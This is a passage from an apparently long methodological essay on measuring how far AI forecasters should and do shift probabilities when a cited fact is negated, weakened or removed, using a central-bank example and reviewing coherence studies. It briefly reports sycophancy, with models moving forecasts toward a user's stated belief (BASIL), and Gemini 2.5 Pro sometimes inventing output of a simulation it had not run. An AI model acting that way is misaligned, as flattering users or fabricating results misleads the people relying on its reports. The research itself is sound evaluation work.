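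A figure exactly on forecast would give a probability of 29%. The probability given the negation, 18%, lies between that and the 12% given the opposite. If the experimenter calculates the shift for the negation but shows the forecaster the opposite, a perfectly coherent forecaster will appear to move 23% too far.

An edit can also weaken a fact by giving it a less reliable source. Suppose the edit replaces the statistics office's report that inflation was below forecast with a newspaper's claim that it was, and the newspaper is right 80% of the time, whether inflation was low or not. If a cut is coming, the newspaper can report low inflation correctly (0.75 × 0.8) or by mistake (0.25 × 0.2), for a total probability of 0.65. If no cut is coming, the total is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2, or 0.35. The likelihood ratio is 0.65/0.35, about 1.86, and the forecast should be 55%. In log-odds, the newspaper's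 claim should therefore move the forecast a little over half as far as the statistics office's report would.

### Negation need not mirror the original

In the inflation example, the report and its negation are equally strong evidence in opposite directions only because the two likelihoods, 0.75 and 0.25, add up to 1. When the likelihoods add up to much less than 1, the fact is rare whether or not the event is coming, so its absence is weak evidence.

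Suppose the bank sometimes announces a cut weeks ahead, with probability 0.20 if it will cut and 0.01 if it will end up not cutting. An announcement has a likelihood ratio of 20 and raises the forecast from 40% to 93%. The absence of an announcement has a ratio of 0.80/0.99, about 0.81, and lowers the forecast only to 35%. An experimenter who assumed that the absence should divide the odds by 20 would expect a fall to about 3% and wrongly conclude that a sound forecaster had moved too little.

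The wording of the negation matters even more here than it did for inflation. Suppose the bank can also announce that there will be *no* cut, with probability 0.01 if a cut is coming and 0.20 if not. Three similar sentences then call for three different forecasts:

- "The bank did not announce a cut" gives 35%, because it might have announced that there would be none.
- "The bank made no announcement" gives 40%, since silence has probability 0.79 in both cases and is no evidence at all.
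- "The bank announced that there will be no cut" gives 3%.

Removing evidence raises a similar problem. Deleting the sentence about the announcement should return the forecast to 40% only if the forecaster then treats it as unknown whether the bank announced a cut. If the remaining passages look like a complete record of the bank's recent statements, a careful reader would infer that it had not announced a cut, and the forecast should be 35%. The experimenter can avoid this ambiguity by stating in every version that the passages are a selection.

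### When another cited fact carries the same news

A small shift can also be correct because the forecaster can get the same information from other evidence. Suppose the rationale cites a fall in fuel prices as well as low inflation. Fuel prices fall in 90% of the months when inflation is below forecast and in 10% of other months, and they affect the bank's decision only through inflation.

Without the inflation report, the fuel news raises the forecast from 40% to 61%, because it has probability 0.70 if a cut is coming and 0.30 if not, a likelihood ratio of 2.33. Once the inflation figure is known, the fuel news adds nothing, so the forecast from both facts is still 67%. Removing the inflation report should therefore lower the forecast from 67% to 61%. That is a shift of 0.25 in log-odds, less than a quarter of the 1.10 that would be right if the report were the only evidence. A forecaster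 that counted both facts in full would multiply the odds by 3 and by 2.33 and reach 82%.

To get the right expected shift, the experimenter must ask for likelihoods conditional on the other evidence. Given that fuel prices fell, a below-forecast report has probability 0.96 if a cut is coming and 0.75 if not. The ratio is 1.29, and its logarithm, 0.25, is the correct expected shift.

Chen and colleagues guard against a related kind of double counting by having the model in their forecasting system give its prior without seeing any evidence, because a prior formed after reading the evidence would count that evidence twice. The model then estimates likelihoods for each item without seeing the others. But likelihoods estimated this way don't account for overlap between items, such as fuel prices and inflation, and simply multiplying them would produce the 82%.

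Negating the inflation report while leaving the fuel news in place should still lower the forecast to 18%, since the official figure overrides a clue about it. When the edited fact is the most direct evidence, reversing it shows a dependence that removing it does not. When both facts are indirect, the presence of the other fact makes the shift after a reversal smaller too. Suppose two newspapers, each right 80% of the time and independent in their mistakes, both report low inflation. The forecast should be 63%. If one reports the opposite instead, the two reports cancel out and the forecast should be 40%, a fall of 0.95 in log-odds. With only one newspaper, the same reversal should lower the log-odds by 1.24.

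### The two forecasts must average to the prior

There is a way to check a forecaster's numbers without asking for any likelihoods. Of the 1,000 occasions counted earlier, the bank cuts on 300 of the 450 with a below-forecast report and on 100 of the other 550. That makes 400 cuts in 1,000, which is the prior. In probabilities:

0.40 = 0.45 × 0.67 + 0.55 × 0.18

By the law of total probability, the forecast made without the fact or its negation must equal the average of the forecasts made with each, weighted by the chance of seeing each.

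Evidence therefore cannot raise the forecast under every possible outcome. If a low report would raise the forecast, a report that is not low must reduce it. The rule also explains why the bank's silence is such weak evidence. An announcement would raise the forecast by 53 percentage points but has only an 8.6% chance of happening. Silence has a 91.4% chance, so a fall of 5 points is enough to balance the rise.

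The rule also gives the expected forecast when the evidence is negated. Suppose a forecaster gives a cut a 40% chance without the report and a 67% chance if the report is below forecast, and gives a below-forecast report a 45% chance. If the report is not below forecast, the probability of a cut must then be (0.40 − 0.45 × 0.67)/0.55, or 18%. Sometimes no forecast for the negation can satisfy the rule. If the forecaster instead gave a below-forecast report a 70% chance, the overall probability of a cut would have to be at least 0.70 × 0.67, or 47%, which is inconsistent with the original 40%.

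Two mistakes are easy to make with this rule. It applies to probabilities and not to log-odds, so the experimenter has to convert back before averaging. It also needs the negation, because the two versions must cover every possibility between them. Putting the opposite's 12% in place of 18% gives an average of 36%, and a coherent forecaster seems to break the rule. (Applied to a forecast that someone revises day after day, the same rule is the basis of martingale tests, which check whether the revisions are predictable.)

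### The update ratio

The experimenter can score the observed shift with the update ratio, which is the observed shift divided by the expected shift, both in log-odds. In the example that opened the section, the forecast fell from 67% to 50%, a shift of −0.69. The expected shift from negation was −2.20, so the update ratio is 0.32.

| Forecast after negation | Observed shift | Update ratio |
|---|---|---|
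| 75% | +0.41 | −0.18 |
| 67% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | −0.69 | 0.32 |
| 40% | −1.10 | 0.50 |
| 18% | −2.20 | 1 |
| 5% | −3.64 | 1.66 |

A forecaster scores 0.50 if it stops relying on the low inflation report when someone negates it, but does not count the negation as evidence against a cut.

The ratio is unreliable when the expected shift is small. If rewording alone moves a forecast by 0.15, the ratio for negating the inflation report changes by only 0.07. But when the forecaster starts with no information and is then told that the bank did not announce a cut, the expected shift is −0.21, and the same 0.15 can turn a ratio of 1 into 0.3 or 1.7. For a control edit, the expected shift is zero, so the ratio is undefined.

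It is therefore better to fit one line through many edits than to average their ratios. The signed regression that Yang and colleagues used for edits with a known direction can do this if the expected shift replaces +1 or −1. The coefficient β is then an overall update ratio that gives the most weight to edits with large expected shifts.

A forecaster can also score a ratio of 1 when its forecasts are wrong. Suppose it answers 75% with the inflation report, though its own likelihoods imply 67%. If it then falls to 25% when the report is negated, it has moved by ln 9 and scores 1, but its own probabilities imply 18%. If it falls to 18% instead, its final forecast is right but it scores 1.18. Experimenters should report the forecasts alongside the ratio.

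### Asking a model for its likelihoods

All of this depends on the forecaster giving usable probabilities. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, had trouble getting them on a very simple problem. The problem describes two hospital colleagues, a man and a woman, and says only that one of them is a doctor and the other a nurse. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet estimated the chance that each was the doctor, then learned that one of them had recently performed surgery and estimated again. The models also estimated what percentage of doctors and of nurses perform surgery. The researchers collected 420 sessions from each model and compared the second estimate with the one implied by Bayes' rule and the model's other answers.

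Both models came about as close to the Bayesian answer as the human participants in an earlier experiment. But in 99–100% of trials, they estimated that exactly 0% of nurses perform surgery. That estimate makes the likelihood ratio infinite and the Bayesian answer certainty, so coming close to it is not very impressive. It also makes an update ratio unusable, because no finite shift would be enough.

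Replacing a probability of 0 with a small number makes the calculation possible, but the result then depends on which number is chosen. If a forecaster gives the bank's announcement a probability of 0.20 in one case and 0 in the other, replacing the zero with 0.01 gives an expected shift of 3.00, while replacing it with 0.001 gives 5.30. The announcement is a poor fact to test with if the forecaster rules it out in one of the two cases, and it may be best to drop it.

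The order of the questions also affected the estimates. When Claude gave the likelihoods first, all 210 of its final estimates were 100%. When it gave them last, the median estimate was 95%. Order also had a large effect on GPT-4o's estimates and a smaller one on the human participants'. Each session was a single conversation, so the model's earlier answers were in its context.

Separate conversations prevent that influence, but they make the answers less consistent. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) took questions about future events from ForecastBench, a forecasting benchmark, and asked three models for the probabilities of related events. They then looked for sets of bets against a model's answers that would win whatever happened. Such a set, called a Dutch book, exists only if the probabilities are incoherent. They tried ten scenarios for each of three rules: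 that the probabilities of all possible outcomes add up to 1, that an event is at least as probable as any narrower event it includes, and that two descriptions of the same event get the same probability.

The violation rate was above 50% for almost every combination of model and rule when each question was asked in its own chat. When all the questions were asked in one chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one of 30 scenarios for Gemma 4 31B. Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules but do not keep a consistent set of beliefs across conversations.

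When a test changes a cited fact, it is fairer to ask for the model's prior, likelihoods and revised forecast in separate chats. In a single chat, the model can calculate a forecast that fits the prior and likelihoods it has already given, so the result would not show how it responds to the changed fact alone. Separate chats add noise to the expected shift, but repeating the questions can reduce it.

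The result also depends on how models are asked for their probabilities. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) asked models directly for a percentage and also asked how many times out of ten they would call a statement true. For GPT-4o mini, the typical gap between the stated forecast and the one implied by its own prior and likelihoods was 20 percentage points with the direct question and 42 with the out-of-ten question. Asking a model to predict its own answers seems to be a poor way to learn its probabilities.

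### How coherent have models been?

*BASIL* studied sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with its user. To separate this from a reasonable response to evidence, Atwell and colleagues needed to know how far the evidence alone should move the model. They calculated this as described above, from the model's own prior and its two likelihoods, on three tasks. In the forecasting task, the model read part of a conversation and predicted how a negotiation or an attempt at persuasion would end. The other two tasks concerned whether an action was moral and whether people in a given country would accept it. With direct questions and no mention of anyone's opinion, the typical gap between the model's answer and the calculated one (a root-mean-square error) ranged from 20 percentage points for GPT-4o mini to 45 for Mistral 7B. Claude Haiku 4.5, at 27 points, did slightly worse than the much smaller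 Phi-4.

These errors are large, since 20 points is the difference between answering 67% and 47%. Some of the error may come from the evidence, which another model wrote for two of the tasks. Two annotators rated 77% of a sample of this evidence for the conversation task as high quality.

Adding "I believe" and an outcome to the prompt moved every model's forecast towards that outcome. This mostly increased the error when the forecast had already moved past the model's Bayesian forecast, but usually reduced it when the forecast had not moved far enough. Atwell and colleagues describe the second case as being right for the wrong reason. The same could happen in a test with altered facts. If the rewritten inflation report also includes an economist's prediction that the bank will not cut, an update ratio near 1 may combine a weak response to inflation with a strong response to the economist.

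Direct measurements of the update ratio are rarer. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) comes closest, with a measure called the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient. The study used models trained only to continue text, not to answer questions, and read the probabilities directly from them. In one example, a speaker's favourite author is either William Shakespeare or Jane Austen, and the evidence is that the speaker prefers reading "social observers". The expected shift is the logarithm of the ratio between the model's probability for the evidence after one author's name and its probability after the other's. The observed shift is the change in the log-odds between the two authors when the evidence is added to the text.

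The coefficient is the correlation between the two shifts over 6,460 combinations of authors (or other alternatives), evidence and preceding conversation. A model that always moved one third of the right distance would score 1, because correlation does not measure the size of the response. The slope of the fitted line does, and it is close to an average update ratio.

| Model | Correlation | Slope | Shifts in the expected direction |
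|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 0.14 billion parameters | 0.48 | 0.35 | 64% |
| GPT-2, 1.6 billion | 0.60 | 0.33 | 68% |
| Llama 3, 1.2 billion | 0.66 | 0.38 | 74% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 0.74 | 0.46 | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3.1 billion | 0.67 | 0.39 | 74% |
| Qwen 2.5, 14.8 billion | 0.74 | 0.48 | 76% |

Larger models were more coherent, but every model shifted its probabilities less than half as far as its own likelihoods implied. Imran and colleagues do not know why. They found a lower slope for evidence to which the models assigned low probability, and suspect that this is part of the reason. Error in the expected shifts would also lower the slope, even if the models responded fully to the evidence. The models had up to about 15 billion parameters and chose between continuations of a sentence, so the result is weak evidence about a current chatbot that states the probability of a rate cut as a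 percentage.

Paleka and colleagues tested forecasts on real questions from two forecasting platforms and from news articles. One of their rules is the averaging rule. In an example, the forecaster gives the chance that the space industry's annual revenue will exceed $1 trillion by the end of 2027, the chance that the Democrats will win the House of Representatives in 2026, and the chance of the first event if the Democrats win and if they don't. Under another rule, the chance of a fact times the chance of the event given that fact must equal the chance of both. For the central bank, this is 0.45 × 0.67, or 0.30. Multiplying the chance of the cut by the chance of the fact given the cut, 0.40 × 0.75, also gives 0.30. Setting the two products equal gives Bayes' rule.

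They asked each question separately and counted a failure when the answers would guarantee a trader at least as much profit as answers of 0.5 to a question and 0.6 to its negation. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed the averaging rule on 47% of the sets of questions from the platforms and 45% of those from news articles. For the product rule, the rates were 41% and 66%. But o1-mini also failed on 56% and 53% of pairs that asked the same question in different words. Rewording could therefore account for many of its failures on the averaging rule, and the experiment did not separate out that effect.

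Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, did separate it, with newer models. Each item gives a model a short set of records, such as the past accuracy of several news sources and what they now report about a factory closure. The model estimates the chance of closure. In other conversations, it estimates the chance that one of the sources is careful, the chance of closure if that source is careful, and the chance of closure if it is careless. For one item, the correct chance that the source is careful is 0.258, and the correct chance of closure is 0.114 if it is careful and 0.374 if it is careless. The overall chance of closure must therefore be 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

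Seven models answered the same 1,590 prompts. GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answer differed from the average implied by its other answers by 0.08 in log-odds, and Claude Opus 5.5's by 0.12. Both gaps are under 2 percentage points. Claude Haiku 5.5 had the largest gap, 0.37. Potash then asked some of the questions in three wordings to see how much of each gap remained. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 had the same average gap, 0.26, but GLM's answers mostly fell on both sides of the coherent value as the wording changed, so averaging several of them would shrink its gap. Gemini's gaps persisted under every wording, so asking again would not remove them.

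The gaps almost disappeared on simple problems that stated every probability. They were widest when the records used words such as "usually" and the claim required several linked statements to all be true. Filbry and colleagues found a similar divide. In one of their tasks, the prompt gave all the probabilities, and a model had to identify a fictional protein from the results of experiments. The models soon drifted far from the correct probabilities without written reasoning, but with it they came close in the version that a formula can solve. In a harder version that needs simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes invented the output of a simulation it had not run, but it did well once it could run code.

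The models struggled more when they had to supply the likelihoods themselves. In a game of twenty questions about animals, Filbry and colleagues compared each model's probabilities with those implied by its own judgments of what the answer to each question would be for each animal. Reasoning helped here too, and Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. But among Potash's models, which all reasoned before answering, the two most coherent wrote the least. Forecasting from news about a central bank is more like the animal game than the protein problem, because nobody gives the forecaster a table of likelihoods.

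### A coherent forecaster can still be wrong

Uninformative forecasts can pass these tests. Paleka and colleagues point out that answering 50% to every question satisfies the averaging rule. Imran and colleagues found the same weakness in an error measure they had considered. If a model assigns the same probability to every continuation, its expected and observed shifts are both zero, so its error is zero. This was part of the reason they chose a correlation instead.

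Informative forecasters can also be coherent but wrong. The rival from the beginning answers 95% after the same inflation report. If it gives a below-forecast report a probability of 0.90 before a cut and 0.03 otherwise, the likelihood ratio is 30 and Bayes' rule requires a forecast of 95%. Its forecast should fall to 6% when the report is negated, and if it does, the update ratio is 1. The rival is wrong to believe that the bank follows inflation so closely, but comparing the rival's own probabilities with each other can't reveal this error.

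Potash could measure this kind of error because every item had a correct answer. When a model's direct answer was within 0.1 of the average implied by its other answers, it still missed the truth by 0.21 to 0.41 in log-odds, depending on the model. Near a probability of 50%, that is roughly 5 to 10 percentage points. Part of this error comes from different readings of words like "usually". Answers more than 0.5 away from the implied average had errors two to five times as large, so incoherence was still a useful warning.

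Evidence from real forecasts is more mixed. Among the forecasters that Paleka and colleagues tested, those that broke the product rule less also had better Brier scores, with correlations of 0.92 on questions from the platforms and 0.71 on questions from news articles. For the averaging rule, the correlations were only 0.20 and −0.11. Better models may simply be both more consistent and more accurate, and the sample of forecasters was small. Adjusting GPT-4o mini's forecasts to satisfy a rule made them more consistent with that rule but not reliably more accurate.

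A poor update ratio also doesn't show which number is wrong. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) gives the example of a forecaster who puts a candidate's chance of winning an election by at least 1% at 40%, and by at least 5% at 50%. At least one of these estimates is wrong, but either raising the first or lowering the second would restore consistency. The paper proposes deciding between them using the evidence and reasoning behind each estimate. Similarly, if a forecast falls only to 50% after the inflation report is negated, the forecast may be too high, or the stated likelihoods of 0.75 and 0.25 may be too extreme. Potash found that the answer calculated from a model's separate probabilities was closer to the truth than its direct answer on only 39–49% of items, so we can't assume that the calculated forecast is the right one.

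A forecast can have an update ratio of 1 even when it moves in the wrong direction. Suppose a forecaster wrongly believes that low inflation makes a cut less likely, and gives a below-forecast inflation report a probability of 0.25 if a cut is coming and 0.75 if it is not. Its forecast of a cut is then 18% after a below-forecast report and 67% after any other report. Weighted by the probability of each report, these average to 40%, as they should, and the update ratio is 1. To find the mistake, the experimenter needs likelihoods from another source, such as other people's judgment or the bank's past decisions.

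## What outside standard can say how far it should move?

The actual outcome can't be used as an outside standard to score a forecast made from an altered report. Suppose January inflation really was below forecast. The bank's March decision is then at least weak evidence about how good the original 67% forecast was. But it can't be used to score the forecast made from the version with high inflation, because we can't observe what the bank would have decided if inflation had been high.

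Intelligence analysts meet the same difficulty when they ask how events would have gone if a government had acted differently. IARPA's *Intelligence Value*, a page from the US agency that funds intelligence research, describes a programme called FOCUS that tried to improve such judgments. Nobody can re-run history, so the programme had hundreds of people predict outcomes in complex simulations instead. A tester of forecasts has several other substitutes to choose from:

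| Substitute | Main cost | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Separate groups of people forecast from the two versions | Dozens of forecasters per version | The whole group may share a mistake |
| Conditional questions ("if inflation is high, what is the chance of a cut?") | Few people, but careful question-writing | People may not react as they expect to |
| Conditional markets | Traders' money, tied up until the condition is settled | Few people trade on unlikely conditions |
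| Ranges from experts | A few hours of experts' time | The range may be too wide to fail anyone |
| Frequencies in historical data | Years of comparable records | Few cases, and the bank may have changed its habits |
| Simulated worlds | A simulator and many runs | The simulator is not the real world |

### Asking people

The cleanest way to make the human comparison is to assign people at random to the original or the altered version. Each person sees only one, so nobody feels obliged to show a difference. If single forecasts vary with a standard deviation of 0.8 in log-odds, then with 50 people per version the estimated difference between versions has a standard error of 0.16. That is precise enough for a reversal that should move the forecast by 2.71, but imprecise for a weakening that should move it by 0.59.

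Adding people to a crowd reduces the noise in its forecast but not the mistakes they share, and on an unfamiliar subject a crowd may know very little. In a small pilot in *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026), ten people read reports on a strategy game and predicted quantities such as the number of cities a civilisation would have. The crowd's average forecast scored 0.154 on an error measure where lower is better, slightly worse than the 0.152 it would have scored by spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers.

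Conditional questions need fewer people because each person answers for both cases. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies forecasting methods, tried this on the question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. For *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), it interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters (generalists with excellent forecasting records) about earlier events that would change their minds, and turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and how likely extinction would be if the event happened and if it did not.

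The researchers ranked the questions by value of information, which combines the size of the update with the chance that the event happens. By this measure, their questions resolving in 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from forecasting platforms. A reversal test should use the updates themselves rather than the ranking, because a fact that would greatly change a forecast scores low if it is very unlikely.

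These updates are only what people expect to think, and they came from a very small group making quick judgments about low probabilities. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking, as the questions begin to resolve in 2030, whether forecasters revise their views as they said they would. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a series on an online forecasting platform, lets anyone answer four of the same conditional pairs, but it runs until 2100. Even then, only one condition in each pair will have been met, so the forecast for the other can never be scored.

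Experts can also give a range instead of a single number, but a range for the forecast itself can be too wide to be useful. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, one group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the other at 0.12%. The odds differ by a factor of about 208, so a range that includes both would rule out very few forecasts.

People who disagree about the probability of an event may still agree about how much a piece of evidence should multiply its odds, because that multiplier doesn't depend on the prior. An experimenter should therefore ask economists how many times more likely high inflation is before a hold than before a cut, rather than how likely a cut would be. Economists may disagree about this ratio too. The essay *All forecasting is conditional forecasting* describes comparing people by which conditions matter most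 to them, and warns that those who disagree often see the world differently in the first place. If half the economists think that the bank watches inflation and half think that it watches wages, their average answer will match neither group's view of the bank.

### Paying for conditional forecasts

Traders in a market have a financial reason to be careful. In a conditional market on the central bank, they would trade a contract that pays out if the bank cuts rates in March, on the condition that January inflation is above forecast. If inflation is at or below forecast, the organiser cancels the trades and returns the money. The price therefore has to reflect the chance of a cut in the high-inflation case alone. An experimenter can record the price just before the inflation release and use it as the standard for the altered version, even if inflation then turns out low.

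In the running example, inflation is above forecast 34% of the time (0.40 × 0.10 + 0.60 × 0.50), so a trader who has studied the question closely gets only a refund about two times in three. Refunds are even more frequent when the condition is much less likely, which makes it hard to attract traders to the conditions that a reversal test often needs.

Using the prices to choose which condition comes true creates a further problem. In a decision market, as *Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions* (2024) describes it, an organiser runs one market for each alternative, uses the prices to choose one, and cancels the trades in the others. A trader may gain by misreporting to influence the choice. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) notes that always choosing the action with the best predicted result does not always reward honest forecasts. Giving every action some chance of selection,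 and adjusting payments to match those chances, can restore the incentive to forecast honestly. Traders don't choose the inflation figure, so a market on it avoids this problem, but a market on what follows if the government replaces the governor might not.

Researchers have also proposed markets for outcomes that nobody can ever verify, which include outcomes in an altered world. These self-resolving markets settle on the traders' own reports instead of an outcome. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) concludes that traders report truthfully in these markets only if they share a common prior, meaning they start from the same probabilities and differ only in what they have learned since. Forecasters who give probabilities of 20% and 0.12% probably do not share a prior.

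### Counting past cases

For a scheduled event such as a rate decision, the bank's own record may be the best source. Suppose that the fictional bank has held 120 meetings:

| Latest inflation report | Meetings with a cut | Meetings without a cut |
|---|---|---|
| Below forecast | 36 | 18 |
| On forecast | 7 | 18 |
| Above forecast | 5 | 36 |
| Total | 48 | 72 |

The odds of a cut were 36:18, or 2:1, after a low report and 5:36 after a high one. Changing the report from low to high should therefore divide the odds by 14.4, a shift of −2.67 in log-odds. This is close to the −2.71 in the earlier example because these counts nearly match the probabilities assumed there.

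The standard error of this shift is the square root of 1/36 + 1/18 + 1/5 + 1/36, which is 0.56. The 95% range runs from −1.57 to −3.76, so a forecast that starts at 67% should end between 4% and 29%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the five cuts that followed high inflation, because five cases are too few to estimate precisely how rare such cuts are.

At eight meetings a year, 120 meetings take 15 years. Halving the range would take about 480 meetings, or 60 years, and few central banks behave the same way for that long. Rate cuts also tend to come in runs, so neighbouring meetings are not independent and the true range is wider than the formula gives. The table shows the effect of an inflation report when nothing else is known. If the prompt also reports fuel prices or the governor's remarks, the experimenter can count only meetings with similar news on those points too, which leaves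 fewer of them.

### Running the altered world

In a simulation, researchers can change a fact and see what happens. Lee, Merrill and Karger use Freeciv, a turn-based strategy game in which civilisations build cities, develop technology and fight. The forecaster reads a report on the game at turn 60 and answers questions about the game 30 to 210 turns later. The researchers then copy the saved game, edit the copy and play it forward. They tried two edits, switching a civilisation's government to a republic and adding 500 gold to its treasury. For all nine models in the comparison, mentioning the edit brought the forecasts closer, on average, to what happened in the edited game.

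A control on Claude Opus 4.5 used a conditional phrase that changed nothing. The Brier score stayed at about 0.17 with that phrase but rose to 0.36 with the real condition, a switch to a republic. The forecasts therefore responded to the content of the condition and not merely to the word "if". But a higher Brier score is worse, so the control is no evidence that the model moved its forecasts well.

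Each edited game was played forward only once, and a single outcome, like a single rate decision, provides little information about a probability. Lee, Merrill and Karger propose playing the same position many times with different random numbers and scoring forecasts against how often the event occurs. For an event with a chance near 50%, 400 runs of each version would estimate the shift with a standard error of about 0.14 in log-odds, which is far more precise than any real central bank's record allows.

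The runs behind this frequency start from one exact position, but the forecaster has only a report of it. If the report leaves out something that affects the result, the fair standard is instead an average over all the positions that would have produced the same report.

It also matters how the fact came to be true. Adding gold to a saved game is an intervention that changes nothing else at that moment. Reading that a civilisation has 500 more gold is news, and such a civilisation probably has a stronger economy too. Similarly, a high inflation figure may be a sign of strong growth, which gives the bank another reason not to cut rates. Rewriting a report gives the forecaster news, so the matching standard comes from generating many separate games and comparing those where the fact happens to hold with those where it does not. Lee, Merrill and Karger describe this method but did not include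 such a set of games in their release.

If a simulated world is simple enough, a formula can give the right probabilities, as in the easier protein problems that Filbry and colleagues set. Without written reasoning, the newer models often picked the most likely protein but gave it far too much or too little probability, which a check on the top answer alone would have missed. But an exact standard like this tests only whether a model can combine likelihoods given in the prompt.

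Freeciv comes closer to ordinary forecasting, since the forecaster must judge what matters. Across 30 models, scores on its yes-or-no questions correlated at 0.43 with scores on real-world questions. But its rules are fixed, and simple programs control its civilisations, so a model could learn to update well there and still misjudge what a committee of economists will decide.

### EvolveCast and the movement of a crowd

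The largest direct use of a human standard is EvolveCast, the framework that Yuan and colleagues built from Metaculus. It contains 1,613 pairs, each matching a yes-or-no question with a news item. Every question has at least 100 forecasts, and the same question can appear with different news items. The researchers treated a new comment on a question as a sign of news. They searched for articles from the week before the comment and kept the one closest to it in meaning.

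Each model answered every question twice. The first prompt gave the question's date and no news, and the second gave a news article's date, title and headline. The standard was the change in the community's forecast between the two dates. For direction, the researchers counted how often the model's forecast and the community's both rose, both fell or both stayed the same. For size, they took the squared difference between the two shifts, and repeated this with each shift measured relative to the level of the forecast.

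They tested three small reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained on its output) and three ordinary models from the same families. They recorded the confidence rating each model gave on a scale from 1 to 10, and also calculated a confidence from the probabilities of the words it produced.

| Model | Same direction, stated confidence | Same direction, word probabilities | Mean squared difference in shift, stated confidence |
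|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 24% | 23% | 0.0262 |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 25% | 25% | 0.0258 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 26% | 25% | 0.0256 |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 7 billion | 35% | 34% | 0.0232 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 22% | 21% | 0.0267 |
| R1-distilled Llama, 8 billion | 34% | 33% | 0.0237 |

Picking "up", "down" or "still" at random would agree with the community a third of the time, so four of the six models did worse than chance. The models did better when the prompt asked only for one of those three words. The distilled Llama model then agreed with the community in 49% of cases, the best result in the study. Giving it every news item so far, instead of only the latest, lowered this to 44%. Telling the models the community's current forecast did not help. After reading the news, all six were on average further from the community than before.

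Yuan and colleagues conclude that the models often move in the right direction but far too little. The figures for stated confidence hardly support the claim about direction, and whether the models move too little depends on the standard used to judge them.

The community's shift reflects everything that happened between the two dates, while the model reads one headline. Suppose the community rises from 55% to 70% over two months, and only the last step, from 66% to 70%, is a response to the headline. That step accounts for 0.18 of the total shift of 0.65 in log-odds. A model that starts at 55% and gives the headline exactly the right weight should rise to just under 60%. This is little more than a quarter of the community's whole movement, so the comparison makes models look more conservative than they are. Supplying all the news items should reduce the problem. Agreement fell instead, but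 even then the model saw only a series of headlines chosen by software, not everything the forecasters had read. The later date in the prompt is also information, because an event with a deadline becomes less likely as time passes without it happening.

The answer scale also makes models look more conservative. The researchers counted any change in the community's forecast as a movement, however small. If the community goes from 61% to 63%, a sensible model answers 6 out of 10 both times, and this counts as a disagreement.

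A rescaling of the community's forecasts works in the opposite direction. Before the comparison, the researchers converted each community probability P with the formula

rescaled forecast = σ(log₂(2P)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

This leaves 50% at 0.50 but turns 55% into 0.53, 70% into 0.62 and 100% into only 0.73. The models' answers did not go through the same formula. The effect is clearest for two imaginary models, one that gives exactly the community's original forecasts and one that never moves:

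| Community's move | Rescaled move | Error of the model that copies it | Error of the model that never moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% to 30% | 0.113 | 0.013 | 0.113 |
| 55% to 70% | 0.085 | 0.065 | 0.085 |
| 70% to 90% | 0.081 | 0.119 | 0.081 |

On the last of these moves, a model that doesn't change its forecast scores better than one that matches the community perfectly. Above about 33%, the formula shrinks the community's moves, so a model that moves too little seems closer to the standard than it is. Between about 5% and 33%, the formula stretches them slightly. It also gives different results for the two sides of a question. A rise from 55% to 70% in the chance of "yes" is the same news as a fall from 45% to 30% in the chance of "no", but the formula converts the rise to a move of 0.085 and the fall to a move of 0.138.

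If the models fell short even of these shrunken moves, the case that they under-update would be stronger than it looks. But the score is a squared difference, so an overshoot of 0.15 counts the same as an undershoot of 0.15. Showing that a score of 0.0232 reflects too little movement would require comparing it with the score of a model that never moved. EvolveCast is therefore good evidence that six small models followed the crowd badly, but only weak evidence that they moved too little. Other experiments test under-updating more directly.

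The crowd itself may also be unreliable. Yuan and colleagues point to Metaculus' record over five years, in which about half of the observed frequencies fell within the 90% interval around perfect calibration, compared with the roughly nine in ten expected from a perfectly calibrated crowd. Even a well-calibrated crowd may be a poor standard, because it can be right on average before and after a piece of news while giving that news the wrong weight. Measuring the crowd's movement over a shorter window would help. If forecasters or traders are active just before and just after a scheduled inflation release, the change in their forecasts or prices over those minutes is mostly a response to the release. The changes in past months with high figures could then serve as a standard for judging the AI's response to the altered report.

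### Setting the standard before the test

These sources usually don't justify an exact figure, but an experimenter can set a weaker standard in advance, such as a range, that a bad forecaster can still fail. The people who set it should not see the model's forecasts first, because they would tend to widen the range to fit them.

The experimenter first establishes which direction the forecast should move. In the central bank example, several people who follow monetary policy independently judge whether each edit should raise or lower the chance of a rate cut. The experimenter drops any edit they disagree about.

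The next standard is the order of the versions, from the highest expected forecast to the lowest: inflation far below forecast, below, barely below, no report, not below, above. To set this order, the experimenter doesn't need likelihood ratios, only agreement that lower inflation makes a cut more likely. The test is still demanding, because six forecasts in random order would match it once in 720 attempts. "Not below" and "above" should produce similar forecasts (18% and 12% in the earlier calculation), so the experimenter might decide beforehand to accept a tie between them.

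The experimenter then sets a range for each shift. For three of the edits, the range comes from the bank's record. The record in this example does not show how far each figure was from the forecast, so the economists have to supply the range for the weakening and strengthening edits. Suppose they agree on a shift of 0.2 to 0.9 in log-odds for each.

| Edit | Sign | Source of the range | Shift in log-odds | Accepted forecast, starting from 67% |
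|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthening | Up | Economists | +0.20 to +0.90 | 71% to 83% |
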